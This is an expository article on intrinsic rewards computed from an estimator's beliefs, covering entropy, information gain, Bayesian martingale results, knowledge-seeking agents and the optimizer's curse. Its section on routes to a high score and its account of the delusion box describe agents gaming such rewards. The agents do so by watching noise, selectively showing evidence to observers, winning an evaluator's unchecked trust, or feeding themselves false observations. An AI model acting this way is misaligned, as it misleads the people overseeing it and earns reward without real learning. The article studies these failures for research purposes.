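# How rewards for information gain and certainty are gamed through the estimator that computes them

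## Rewards computed from a belief: definitions and ways to score high

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives numerical scores called rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more of them. Many rewards come from the task itself, such as points in a video game or the forward speed of a simulated robot. When a task rarely gives rewards, an untrained agent may never receive one to learn from, so designers add an "intrinsic" reward that is available at every step. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines the total reward as $r_t = r_t^e + \beta r_t^i$, where $r_t^e$ is the task's reward, $r_t^i$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward.

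Many intrinsic rewards depend on what happens to a belief, meaning a probability distribution over what might be true. The agent may be rewarded when a prediction fails, an uncertainty shrinks or an onlooker grows more confident. The estimator, which holds the belief and turns it into a number, may be a neural network that predicts the next video frame, a language model that grades answers, or a person. Such rewards were first used for exploring robots and game players, and later for language models. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey methods that reward a language model for its own confidence, for lower entropy or for information gain. They warn that overconfidence may cause reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. All belief-based rewards carry the risk of reward hacking, because they track a number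 inside the estimator that can change without the agent learning about the world.

### Entropy, surprisal and information gain

Take a sealed box that holds one of eight objects, all equally likely as far as the estimator can tell.

The entropy of a belief $p$ is its average uncertainty, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. For the box it is 3 bits. If a hint rules out four of the objects, it falls to 2. (Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

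The surprisal of an outcome $x$ is $-\log_2 p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the estimator assigned to $x$ beforehand. An outcome with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Entropy is the expected surprisal under $p$.

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the belief. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old,

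$$D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\log_2\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

The hint about the box yields 1 bit, and opening the box without any hint yields 3.

In both cases the gain equals the fall in entropy, but this can fail for a single observation. If an estimator is 90% sure of one of two answers and new evidence leaves it at 50–50, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so the fall is negative, while the divergence is 0.74 bits. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, prefers the divergence because it is never negative. The two measures agree on average if the estimator updates its beliefs consistently by the rules of probability. A reward computed for each observation must still use one or the other, and the choice affects training. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*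 (2026) scores the fall in uncertainty, so a misleading retrieved document can give a language-model agent a negative gain.

The order of the two beliefs in the formula can matter. Baldi puts the old belief first and remarks that the asymmetry is harmless in most cases. The box is an exception, because opening it cuts the probability of seven objects to zero, which makes the divergence infinite when the old belief comes first.

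### Three objectives and where they came from

Designers have built three different rewards out of these quantities, and the word "surprise" turns up in descriptions of all of them.

Information gain is the oldest of these rewards. In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed a measure of the information an experiment provides. The measure builds on Shannon's theory of communication and starts from what the experimenter believed beforehand. Lindley meant it for experiments done to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

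The prediction-error reward came from robotics and neural networks around 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the early version, in which a controller acts, a "world model" predicts what the controller will sense next, and the controller earns reward whenever the prediction is wrong. As the model learned from its mistakes, the reward was supposed to shrink until the controller got "bored" and moved on. This works only where the model can learn. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there and the controller keeps earning reward for them.

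Schmidhuber's remedy was the learning-progress reward, which is given for improvement in prediction instead of for error. A further module estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are, and the controller maximizes the expected sum of $\gamma^{\,t-t_0}\,\Delta o_C(t+1)$, where $\Delta o_C$ is the change in estimated reliability and $\gamma$ discounts later changes. In an artificial world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others regular, the model's error on the regular ones fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. By 1995, this work had led to a reward close to Lindley's measure. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes that reward as proportional to the divergence between the predictor's beliefs before and after an observation.

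Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the two curiosity rewards side by side in modern notation. Let $P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the learned model gives to the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$r_{\text{error}} = -\log P_{\phi}(s'\mid s,a), \qquad r_{\text{progress}} = \log P_{\phi_t}(s'\mid s,a) - \log P_{\phi_{t-k}}(s'\mid s,a),$$

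where $\phi_t$ is the current model and $\phi_{t-k}$ is the model from $k$ updates earlier. If the older model gave the outcome probability one eighth and the newer one gives it one half, the progress is 2 bits. The flaw in the error reward appears once its average is split in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P_\phi] = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,P_\phi).$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of the next state. As the model becomes accurate, the divergence term shrinks to zero, but the entropy term remains because it depends only on $P$.

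Achiam and Sastry nonetheless defended the error reward. They argued that an exploration bonus is most useful long before the model is accurate, so an agent may well find the task's real rewards before noise dominates the bonus. Their simulated control tasks gave this argument some support, since the error reward did well on all of them and learning progress did well on only some. Rewarding improvement in the model removes the attraction to noise, but the reward can be weak. In one simple task, the model converged so early that the progress reward was zero throughout.

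The remaining objective rewards low surprise instead of high surprise. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards an agent with $\log p_\theta(s)$, where $p_\theta$ is a running estimate of which states the agent has been visiting, so familiar states score high and strange ones score low. It was inspired by the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that living things persist by keeping to conditions they can predict. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) writes the surprise-minimizing and surprise-maximizing rewards as the same formula with opposite signs. Both depend on how well the old belief fitted what happened next, while information gain depends on how the belief changes.

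### The television and the box

Suppose a television sits beside the sealed box. Each look at it shows one of eight channels, drawn uniformly and independently, and the estimator already models the draws this way. The first look at either the box or the television carries 3 bits of surprisal. Ten looks at each give the following totals.

| Objective | Television | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize prediction error | +30 bits | +3 bits |
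| Minimize surprise | −30 bits | −3 bits |
| Maximize information gain | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Splitting average surprisal into entropy and divergence explains the first row. The television's 3 bits are all entropy in the world, so they recur on every look. The box's 3 bits are all divergence and disappear after one look, because the object inside is fixed and only the estimator's initial belief made it unpredictable.

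An agent rewarded for prediction error will therefore watch the television forever, a failure known as the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise prefers the box to the television, but would do better still facing a blank wall, which is the basis of the dark room problem. Only the agent rewarded for information gain opens the box, and after that nothing in the room gives it more reward. Schmidhuber makes the same point with many boxes. Red boxes contain new patterns that are easy to learn, blue boxes contain white noise, and an agent rewarded for learning progress settles on opening the next unopened red box.

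The zero in the television's column depends on two assumptions. One is that the estimator already has a correct model of how the television works. Otherwise, early observations would produce some gain by improving its estimates of the channel frequencies. Baldi discusses a screen that suddenly fills with "white snow". The viewer's beliefs change a great deal at first, but within seconds the viewer expects snow, and further frames produce almost no gain even though they carry megabytes of Shannon information. In the simple cases Baldi works through, the gain per observation shrinks roughly as $1/N$ after $N$ observations.

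The other assumption is that the reward scores a belief about lasting facts. In the table, these are which object is in the box and how the television behaves. A designer could instead score the belief about which channel is showing now. That belief changes by 3 bits on every look, so the television scores 30 again. Information gain resists noise only if the designer chooses the right belief to score.

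### Noise and ignorance

The room contains both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no data can remove (the television's next channel), and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance that data can remove (the contents of the box). A curious agent should pursue the epistemic kind, but it cannot observe the two separately. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) breaks a model's expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. More experience can shrink the variance, but the agent observes only the sum, which may be large because the world is noisy or because the model has the wrong form.

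The standard equation for separating the kinds of uncertainty splits total predictive entropy into an "aleatoric" part and the expected information gain about the model's parameters. The split is 3 plus 0 for the television and 0 plus 3 for the box. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that every term in the equation comes from the model's present beliefs. The "aleatoric" part is only the model's estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be badly wrong. For example, an estimator that wrongly assigned probability to a hidden schedule behind the channels would compute a positive information gain from pure noise.

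Even a correct estimator cannot sort uncertainty into "reducible" and "irreducible" until someone specifies which data it may gather. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a construction much like the room. A hidden bit determines what happens at one location, but all the training data come from another, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. No amount of that data reduces the uncertainty about the hidden bit, yet a single observation at the first location removes all of it. Likewise, watching the television a thousand times does not reduce the uncertainty about the box. The distinction also depends on the estimator's computing power. Schmidhuber notes that the digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, although a very short program generates them. If such a program drove the television, its output would look like noise to an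 estimator that could not discover the program, but one that could would learn to predict it.

### Whose belief the reward scores

In the cases so far, the estimator has learned from everything the agent saw. In many systems it is part of the agent, as in Schmidhuber's controller with its world model. The reward for the same observation then changes as the estimator learns, so an observation that earned 3 bits yesterday can earn nothing today. Berseth and colleagues point out that each action of their agent changes both its state and the model that scores that state, so a good policy has to account for how the agent's beliefs will change.

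A designer can also freeze the estimator, holding its parameters fixed while the policy trains. If a frozen estimator keeps no memory between looks, the box yields 3 bits of surprisal every time it is opened, so ten looks give 30 bits, and prediction error no longer distinguishes the box from the television. Achiam and Sastry used a frozen model as a control, rewarding their agent with the surprisal under a network that kept its initial random parameters. With this bonus, the agent solved one easy task and failed on most of the others. An estimator's beliefs can still change while its parameters are fixed. For example, a language model that is not being trained still conditions on the text in its context, so its probabilities for an answer change with each new passage.

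In the remaining arrangement, the belief belongs to an observer, such as a human evaluator or a judge model. The agent may already know that the box contains a teapot, so it gains no information from opening it, while the observer would gain 3 bits. The observer's belief can also change while the box stays shut. If the agent announces "teapot" and the observer trusts it completely, the observer goes from one-eighth confidence to certainty, even if the box actually contains a clock. Either way, the information gain is 3 bits, and a certainty reward, which depends only on confidence, is at its maximum.

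### Routes to a high score

An agent whose reward depends on a belief can raise it in four ways.

- It can learn about the world. The agent opens the box, and the estimator's belief ends up closer to the truth.
- It can change the world so that it is easier or harder to predict. An agent that loses points for surprise unplugs the television, and one that gains points for prediction error switches on a second. Information gain is open to this as well: the agent has the objects swapped out of sight, lets the estimator know of the swap, and opens the box again. Ten rounds yield 30 bits, all of them about an ignorance the agent created.
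- It can choose what the estimator sees. Sitting in front of the television is the plainest case. With an observer, the agent might show the photographs that suggest a teapot and keep back the others.
- It can change the estimator. An agent might feed a learning model data that make it overconfident, or win an evaluator's trust so that later claims go unchecked. When a language model's reward is its own confidence, this needs no scheme at all, because the training step that adjusts the policy also adjusts the parameters that compute the score.

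Designers adopt these rewards to encourage learning. A belief that became sharp because someone looked in the box is useful to anyone who needs to know what is inside. The other ways to score high can produce the same number of bits without making a person any better at predicting things the agent did not arrange. Training may still favour them, since it reinforces whatever earns more reward, and talking to an observer usually takes less effort than running an experiment.

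Changing the world to make it more predictable is sometimes useful. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter from changeable weather and then enjoys steady conditions. Keeping a Tetris board clear or a walking robot upright is similar, because disorder develops unless the agent acts skillfully to prevent it. In these settings the predictable state happens to be the one people want, but nothing in the reward ensures this. Hugessen and colleagues observed an agent earning the reward by standing still in a maze, which meets the objective just as well.

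## Theory: what holds when the estimator reasons correctly

A designer might hope that, with a good enough estimator, an agent could score high only by learning. An ideal estimator assigns nonzero probability to every hypothesis that could be true, is given the agent's policy, and updates by Bayes' rule, which raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the observation. Two results limit how any policy can change the probabilities such an estimator assigns.

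### Two facts about a Bayesian estimator

Let $w(\nu)$ be the estimator's probability for hypothesis $\nu$ before an observation, and let $\nu(e)$ be the probability of observation $e$ under $\nu$ and the agent's policy. The estimator's prediction for $e$ is the weighted average $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. After the agent observes $e$, Bayes' rule updates the probability of $\nu$ to $w(\nu\mid e)=w(\nu)\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$.

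*The expected later belief equals the present belief.* To find the expectation, weight each possible new belief by $\xi(e)$, the probability of the observation that would produce it. The $\xi(e)$ in Bayes' rule cancels:

$$\sum_e \xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)=\sum_e w(\nu)\,\nu(e)=w(\nu).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities a hypothesis gives to all possible observations add up to 1. Statisticians call the result the martingale property. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the intuition that a Bayesian agent that could predict the direction of its next update would already have made that update.

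*The expected entropy never rises.* The derivation in *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to idealized learning agents, comes down to this:

$$H(w)-\sum_e \xi(e)\,H\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\big)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,D(\nu\,\|\,\xi)\ \ge 0.$$

The first equality expresses both entropies as averages of log probabilities. The next uses Bayes' rule, by which $w(\nu\mid e)/w(\nu)$ equals $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. The result is an average of divergences, which are never negative. This average is zero only when every hypothesis with nonzero weight makes the same prediction, so that the observation cannot help distinguish them.

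Suppose an estimator assigns a probability of 0.5 to "yes" on a yes-or-no question, and a test is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. A positive result raises the probability to 0.8 and a negative one lowers it to 0.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average probability after the test is still 0.5. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits in either case, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits.

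From a starting belief of 0.9, the same test comes out positive 74% of the time. A positive result raises the belief to 0.973 and a negative result lowers it to 0.692, so the average belief is still 0.9. The negative result nearly doubles the entropy, from 0.47 bits to 0.89, but the average entropy over both results falls to 0.36 bits.

Therefore, no policy can push this estimator toward a chosen answer on average. Suppose the agent tries to get a "yes" by starting from 0.5 and repeating the test once if the first result is negative. The chance that the belief ends at 0.5 or higher rises from 50% to 66%, but a second negative result lowers the belief to 0.06, and the average stays at 0.5. If the agent instead reports only positive results, an estimator that accounts for this policy treats silence as a negative result and moves to 0.2. An observer who ignored how the agent selected the evidence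 would stay at 0.5 after silence, so their belief would drift upward on average.

These averages use the estimator's own probabilities. An agent that already knows the answer is "yes" expects one test to move the estimator's belief from 0.5 to 0.68, since a positive result is four times as likely as a negative one. The agent can therefore predict that the belief will move toward the truth on average.

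A policy can still choose which questions to investigate, so it can test one hypothesis and never test another. The expected total reward for information gain about a fixed question cannot exceed the estimator's initial entropy, which is 1 bit for the yes-or-no question, however many tests the agent runs. If "certainty" means low entropy, a certainty reward is the same on average as an information gain reward, so with this estimator the agent can expect to increase confidence only by supplying evidence.

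Both results apply only to an unknown that stays fixed, so they do not rule out an agent swapping the objects in the sealed box to earn the same bits again.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents closes that loophole by scoring the agent's belief about how the whole environment works. Each hypothesis is a complete program that predicts what would follow any sequence of actions. The theory grew out of AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward-maximizing agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI can settle on a poor policy because it concludes too early that further exploration is not worthwhile. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent with no external reward, whose only aim is to explore its world.

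There are two main versions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ under each of them. With $e$ now standing for all the observations up to some horizon, the formulas are, in slightly simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{Ent}}^{\pi}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}^{\pi}\big[-\log_2 \xi(e\mid h)\big],\qquad V_{\text{IG}}^{\pi}(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,D\big(\nu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi}\mid h\big).$$

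The entropy-seeking agent maximizes $V_{\text{Ent}}$, its expected surprisal. The information-seeking agent maximizes $V_{\text{IG}}$, the expected fall in entropy from the proof above, extended to a sequence of future observations. The two values differ by the average randomness that the hypotheses themselves predict.

The 80% test has an entropy-seeking value of 1 bit because its two results are equally likely. Of that, 0.28 bits are information and 0.72 bits are noise from the test's errors. The eight-channel television has an entropy-seeking value of 3 bits, all of it noise, so the entropy-seeking agent prefers the television, while the information-seeking agent prefers the test. *AIXIjs* notes that an entropy-seeker will value a generator with a large enough range of random outputs above everything else in the environment.

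In environments without randomness, the noise term vanishes and the two agents coincide. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that both are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. That is, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best value available from its current situation. Orseau's original proof also restricted the horizon to a certain class of functions.

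*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) develops the information-seeking version for random environments. The agent works with any countable set of hypotheses and any prior over them. The paper proves that the agent does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. A Bayesian reward-seeker is only guaranteed to learn to predict the consequences of following its own policy.

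These guarantees require a finite horizon, discounting, or (for information gain) a prior with finite entropy, because the values may not converge over an infinite horizon. The estimator's probabilities must also add up to 1, which the standard prior over programs doesn't ensure because some programs stop producing output. In an example from Leike and Hutter, there are two possible environments and two actions. One action produces an observation only 10% of the time, but that observation identifies the true environment. The other produces an observation half the time, but it is the same in both environments and so uninformative. Without normalization, the entropy-seeking agent values the informative action at 0.432 bits and the uninformative one at 0.5, so it picks the uninformative one.

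Optimal exploration also doesn't always end in certainty about the truth. Some hypotheses make identical predictions about everything the agent will ever see, or differ only in what they predict after some future date. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday.

### The delusion box

An agent in the real world has some control over its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. At each step, the agent sends the box a program that turns the true observation into the one the agent receives. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. They compare what four kinds of agent would do with the box.

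| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Shows itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching the goal | Produces the shortest sequence that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the environment | Avoids using it consistently |

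The reward-seeker's choice depends on how likely it thinks the box is to exist. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, and possibly sooner. For an expected reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and exploration can raise the probability well above that.

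The prediction-seeker has a similar motive, because a complex world causes prediction errors and a constant signal soon causes none. Once the agent is fairly sure that the box exists, it uses the box to replace its observations of the world with a constant signal. Its beliefs about its next observation are then accurate and confident, so correct reasoning does not prevent gaming when the reward depends on beliefs about the wrong thing.

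The knowledge-seeker gains nothing by the same trick, because it wrote the box's program and so learns nothing from the output except that the box exists. Everything else it could learn is in the environment, which the box hides when in use. The agent might still use the box for a while to find out how it works, and Ring and Orseau claim only that it will not use the box consistently. Their argument assumes an agent that already knows the true environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

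That argument assumes deterministic environments. A box that could generate random bits would attract an entropy-seeking agent for the same reason the television does, but an information-seeking agent would still gain nothing from it.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, accepts that self-delusion is a real problem but says that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal without being complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves present them as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Hibbard also says that the knowledge-seeker avoids self-delusion only because it has a very specialized objective, while people want agents that do other things.

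Hibbard instead proposes that the agent infer a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then compute its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight. Their owner believes they are resting in the kitchen and values their actual condition, so a false picture of happy dogs would be worth nothing. An agent that computes utility this way has no reason to falsify its observations, since that would only make it worse at improving the things it values.

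The approach requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model the agent ends up with. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples and gives no proof for a broad class of agents. The approach also needs an accurate model, because errors in the estimator would bring back much of the trouble the design is meant to remove. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this danger with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

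### Trivial facts and dangerous experiments

Information gain measures the number of bits learned, regardless of what they are about. Opening the sealed box yields 3 bits, even if it holds only a teapot. Using the 80% test to check whether a bridge is about to collapse yields 0.28 bits. An information-seeking agent with time for only one of these opens the box. Ring and Orseau write approvingly that their knowledge-seeker is "interested in every part of its environment", but such an agent would also spend effort learning the exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach. A designer can restrict the scored belief to questions that matter, but choosing those questions requires a value judgement that none of these theorems provides.

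The measure also doesn't account for the damage an experiment does. Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, which makes sense because a trap would end its supply of information. But the measure gives the agent no reason to avoid an experiment that injures people without reducing what the agent can learn later.

A theorem by Cohen and colleagues makes the danger of thorough exploration precise. It assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, a reward-seeking agent guaranteed to become strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated", because an advanced agent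 that can no longer reach any means of destroying itself has lost much of its power to act.

The proof first shows that an agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must keep trying every plan for as long as the occasion keeps arising. If it gave up on a plan after a finite number of tries, there would still be a computable environment that matches everything seen so far but in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue.

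The theorem bears on information gain because of how known agents of this type explore. BayesExp, for instance, follows an information-seeking policy whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero. It satisfies a weaker form of optimality, but a slightly weaker version of the theorem covers it. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a sufficient height would let him fly, a question he never resolved. An agent with this optimality guarantee would have to resolve it.

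Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which uses expected information gain only to decide when to explore and leaves the exploring to a mentor, possibly a human. They prove that, if the agent's effective planning horizon stays bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and its reliance on the mentor falls to zero. The safety comes from the mentor, whom the designer must trust not to try anything disastrous, while the estimator's correct reasoning only determines when the mentor explores.

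### From ideal agents to trained ones

The two Bayesian facts hold for any estimator that updates by Bayes' rule, even one with only two hypotheses. The results about knowledge-seeking agents require much more, since their estimator weighs every computable environment, which no computer can do exactly. Leike and Hutter showed that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by revising its answers until they settle on the right ones, but nobody can tell in general when they have settled. For exactly optimal policies, the best method they found requires more than such a program can do, and they suspect that no better method exists. The proofs therefore show what the objective favours when the estimator is perfect, but they don't bound the errors of a neural network after a finite amount of training.

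Researchers can test whether a trained model has the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A judge model rated the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief, and it should be zero on average for a Bayesian whose starting beliefs are well calibrated. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups, which means their beliefs tended to move further in the direction they first leaned.

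A positive slope could also come from a sound reasoner that starts out too cautious, because the martingale property averages over the reasoner's own expectations, not over real outcomes. But then the predictable updates should improve accuracy. He et al. found that larger scores went with worse predictions on forecasting questions, which fits entrenchment better.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities directly from the model instead of using a judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers in view. No new evidence arrived, so the average belief should not have moved. It shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Levelling off is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. Showing the model a few independently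 drawn answers at the start removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning against the drift also reduced it without lowering accuracy. Without either fix, a model could earn a reward for belief change over those first few answers without learning anything about the question.

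## Theory: what an optimizer gains from an estimator's errors

No policy can push an ideal estimator's beliefs in a chosen direction on average, but real estimators make errors. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated information gain tends to pick one whose gain the estimator has overestimated. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent doesn't know the errors exist.

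### The best-looking experiment

Suppose an agent can run one of 100 experiments, each of which would yield 0.1 bits of information on average. Its estimate for each experiment is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The largest of 100 normal draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent picks the experiment with the highest estimate, that estimate will therefore be about 0.1 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 bits, even though the experiment yields only 0.1 bits on average.

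Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the expected disappointment can be substantial. In their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The excess grows with the number of options, so with 10,000 experiments in the earlier example, the top experiment would appear to be worth about 0.87 bits. Training a policy also searches for high estimates, so longer training can raise the reward while the information stays at 0.1 bits.

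So far the agent loses nothing by its choice, because the experiments are equally good. But if we add a better experiment, one that yields 0.3 bits and that the estimator scores exactly, the agent picks it only if all 100 noisy estimates fall below 0.3. The probability of that is about 3 in 100 million, so the agent almost always picks a worse experiment whose yield the estimator overestimates.

The simplest remedy is a held-out check, which estimates the winner's value again using data that weren't used to choose it. In the example, the second estimate averages 0.1 bits. The check requires extra computation or experiments, and if the agent then searches for actions that also pass it, the second estimate becomes part of the selection. The check also can't detect errors that both estimates share, such as a wrong assumption about how the experiment works.

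Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate toward the typical value. If a designer knows that true gains vary around 0.1 bits with a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2. The 0.6-bit winner then drops to 0.2 bits, and the agent correctly prefers the 0.3-bit experiment. This adjustment requires knowing the size of the errors and the usual range of gains.

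### When no hypothesis is true

Errors are harder to correct when the estimator is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the process that produces its data. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) derived three ways to score how informative a measurement would be. All three assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and MacKay warned that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

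Suppose the 80% test is broken and its results are coin flips, but the estimator still treats it as 80% accurate. From a starting belief of 0.5, the estimator computes an expected gain of 0.28 bits from the test, as before. A working test that is right 75% of the time has an expected gain of only 0.19 bits, so an agent seeking information picks the broken one. Each result multiplies or divides the estimator's odds by four. After 100 results, there is a 76% chance that one answer leads by at least four results, which puts the estimator's probability for that answer above 99% even though it is as likely to be wrong as right.

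A wrong model can also lead the agent to measure in the wrong places. For example, an agent might fit a straight line to data that follow $y = x^2$ between −1 and 1. If the true relationship were a line, measurements at the two ends would be the most informative. But both ends give $y = 1$, so the fitted line is flat at 1 and misses the dip in the middle. Measurements spread evenly over the range would give a flat line at one third, and its average squared error would be one sixth as large.

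*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) analyses this mismatch between the data an agent selects and the cases it later meets. Earlier work had shown that the mismatch amplifies a misspecified model's errors. Tang and colleagues found that the selected data can also amplify or dampen error in a separate way, and they proposed a selection rule that accounts for both effects. The rule's penalty for unrepresentative data requires a reference set of test cases, which a designer may not have.

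Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that expected information gain uses the model twice, to predict which results will occur and to determine how the estimator updates on them. In one of their simulations, the estimator assumed normally distributed noise, but the real noise had more extreme values. In another, an A/B test comparing two variants, real counts varied more than the estimator assumed. Across 10,000 simulated experiments in each setting, the standard measure reported larger gains than a more cautious one, but the larger gains were partly overconfidence, since the true values fell outside the estimator's ranges far too often.

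Their remedy treats design as a game against an opponent who may change how the data arise, within a limited budget. The best response is to weaken each update by raising the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\alpha(\theta\mid x)\propto p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity and $x$ is the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a lead of eight results from the broken test would give the estimator a confidence of 75% instead of 99.998%. But a working test would also need ten times the lead to produce any given confidence.

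In the A/B test, the best robust design, at $\alpha \approx 0.15$, cut the typical error in the estimates from 0.106 to 0.071. The standard criterion assigned 41 of the 100 subjects to one variant, while the robust design assigned it none, so the estimate for that variant came from the prior alone. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case designs may be too conservative, and they prove that every design looks worthless as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The experimenter must choose $\alpha$ before seeing the data, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, treats the equivalent choice of how large an error to guard against as an open problem.

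*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that is less sensitive to model error. This method performed about as well as standard design when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) instead scores an experiment partly by how well it could reveal that the model is wrong. Such a check would be decisive for the broken test, because a test that is 80% accurate should not split its results evenly over 100 trials. However, a designer must describe the alternatives to the model before computing this score.

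### Estimating the information itself

Even with a correct model, expected information gain is hard to calculate. The estimator must average over every result an experiment might produce and, for each result, over every hypothesis that might explain it. Computers usually approximate both averages by random sampling. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) report in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* that the error of this nested sampling shrinks only with the cube root of the amount of computation, so halving the error takes about eight times as much.

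The approximation can fail on the sealed box, which is worth 3 bits to open. To estimate that value, a program picks one of the eight objects as the box's contents and draws seven more guesses at random. It uses the fraction of guesses that match the picked object as the probability of seeing it, and the surprisal of that probability as the estimated information. There is a 39% chance that no guess matches, which makes the estimated probability zero and the estimated information infinite.

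On average, this method gives an upper bound on the true information. Foster and colleagues find that it fails mainly in this way, when the samples omit the hypotheses that explain the result. They fix this by counting the original imagined object among the samples. At least one of the eight samples now matches, so the estimate can never exceed 3 bits. It averages about 2.25 bits, which makes it a lower bound.

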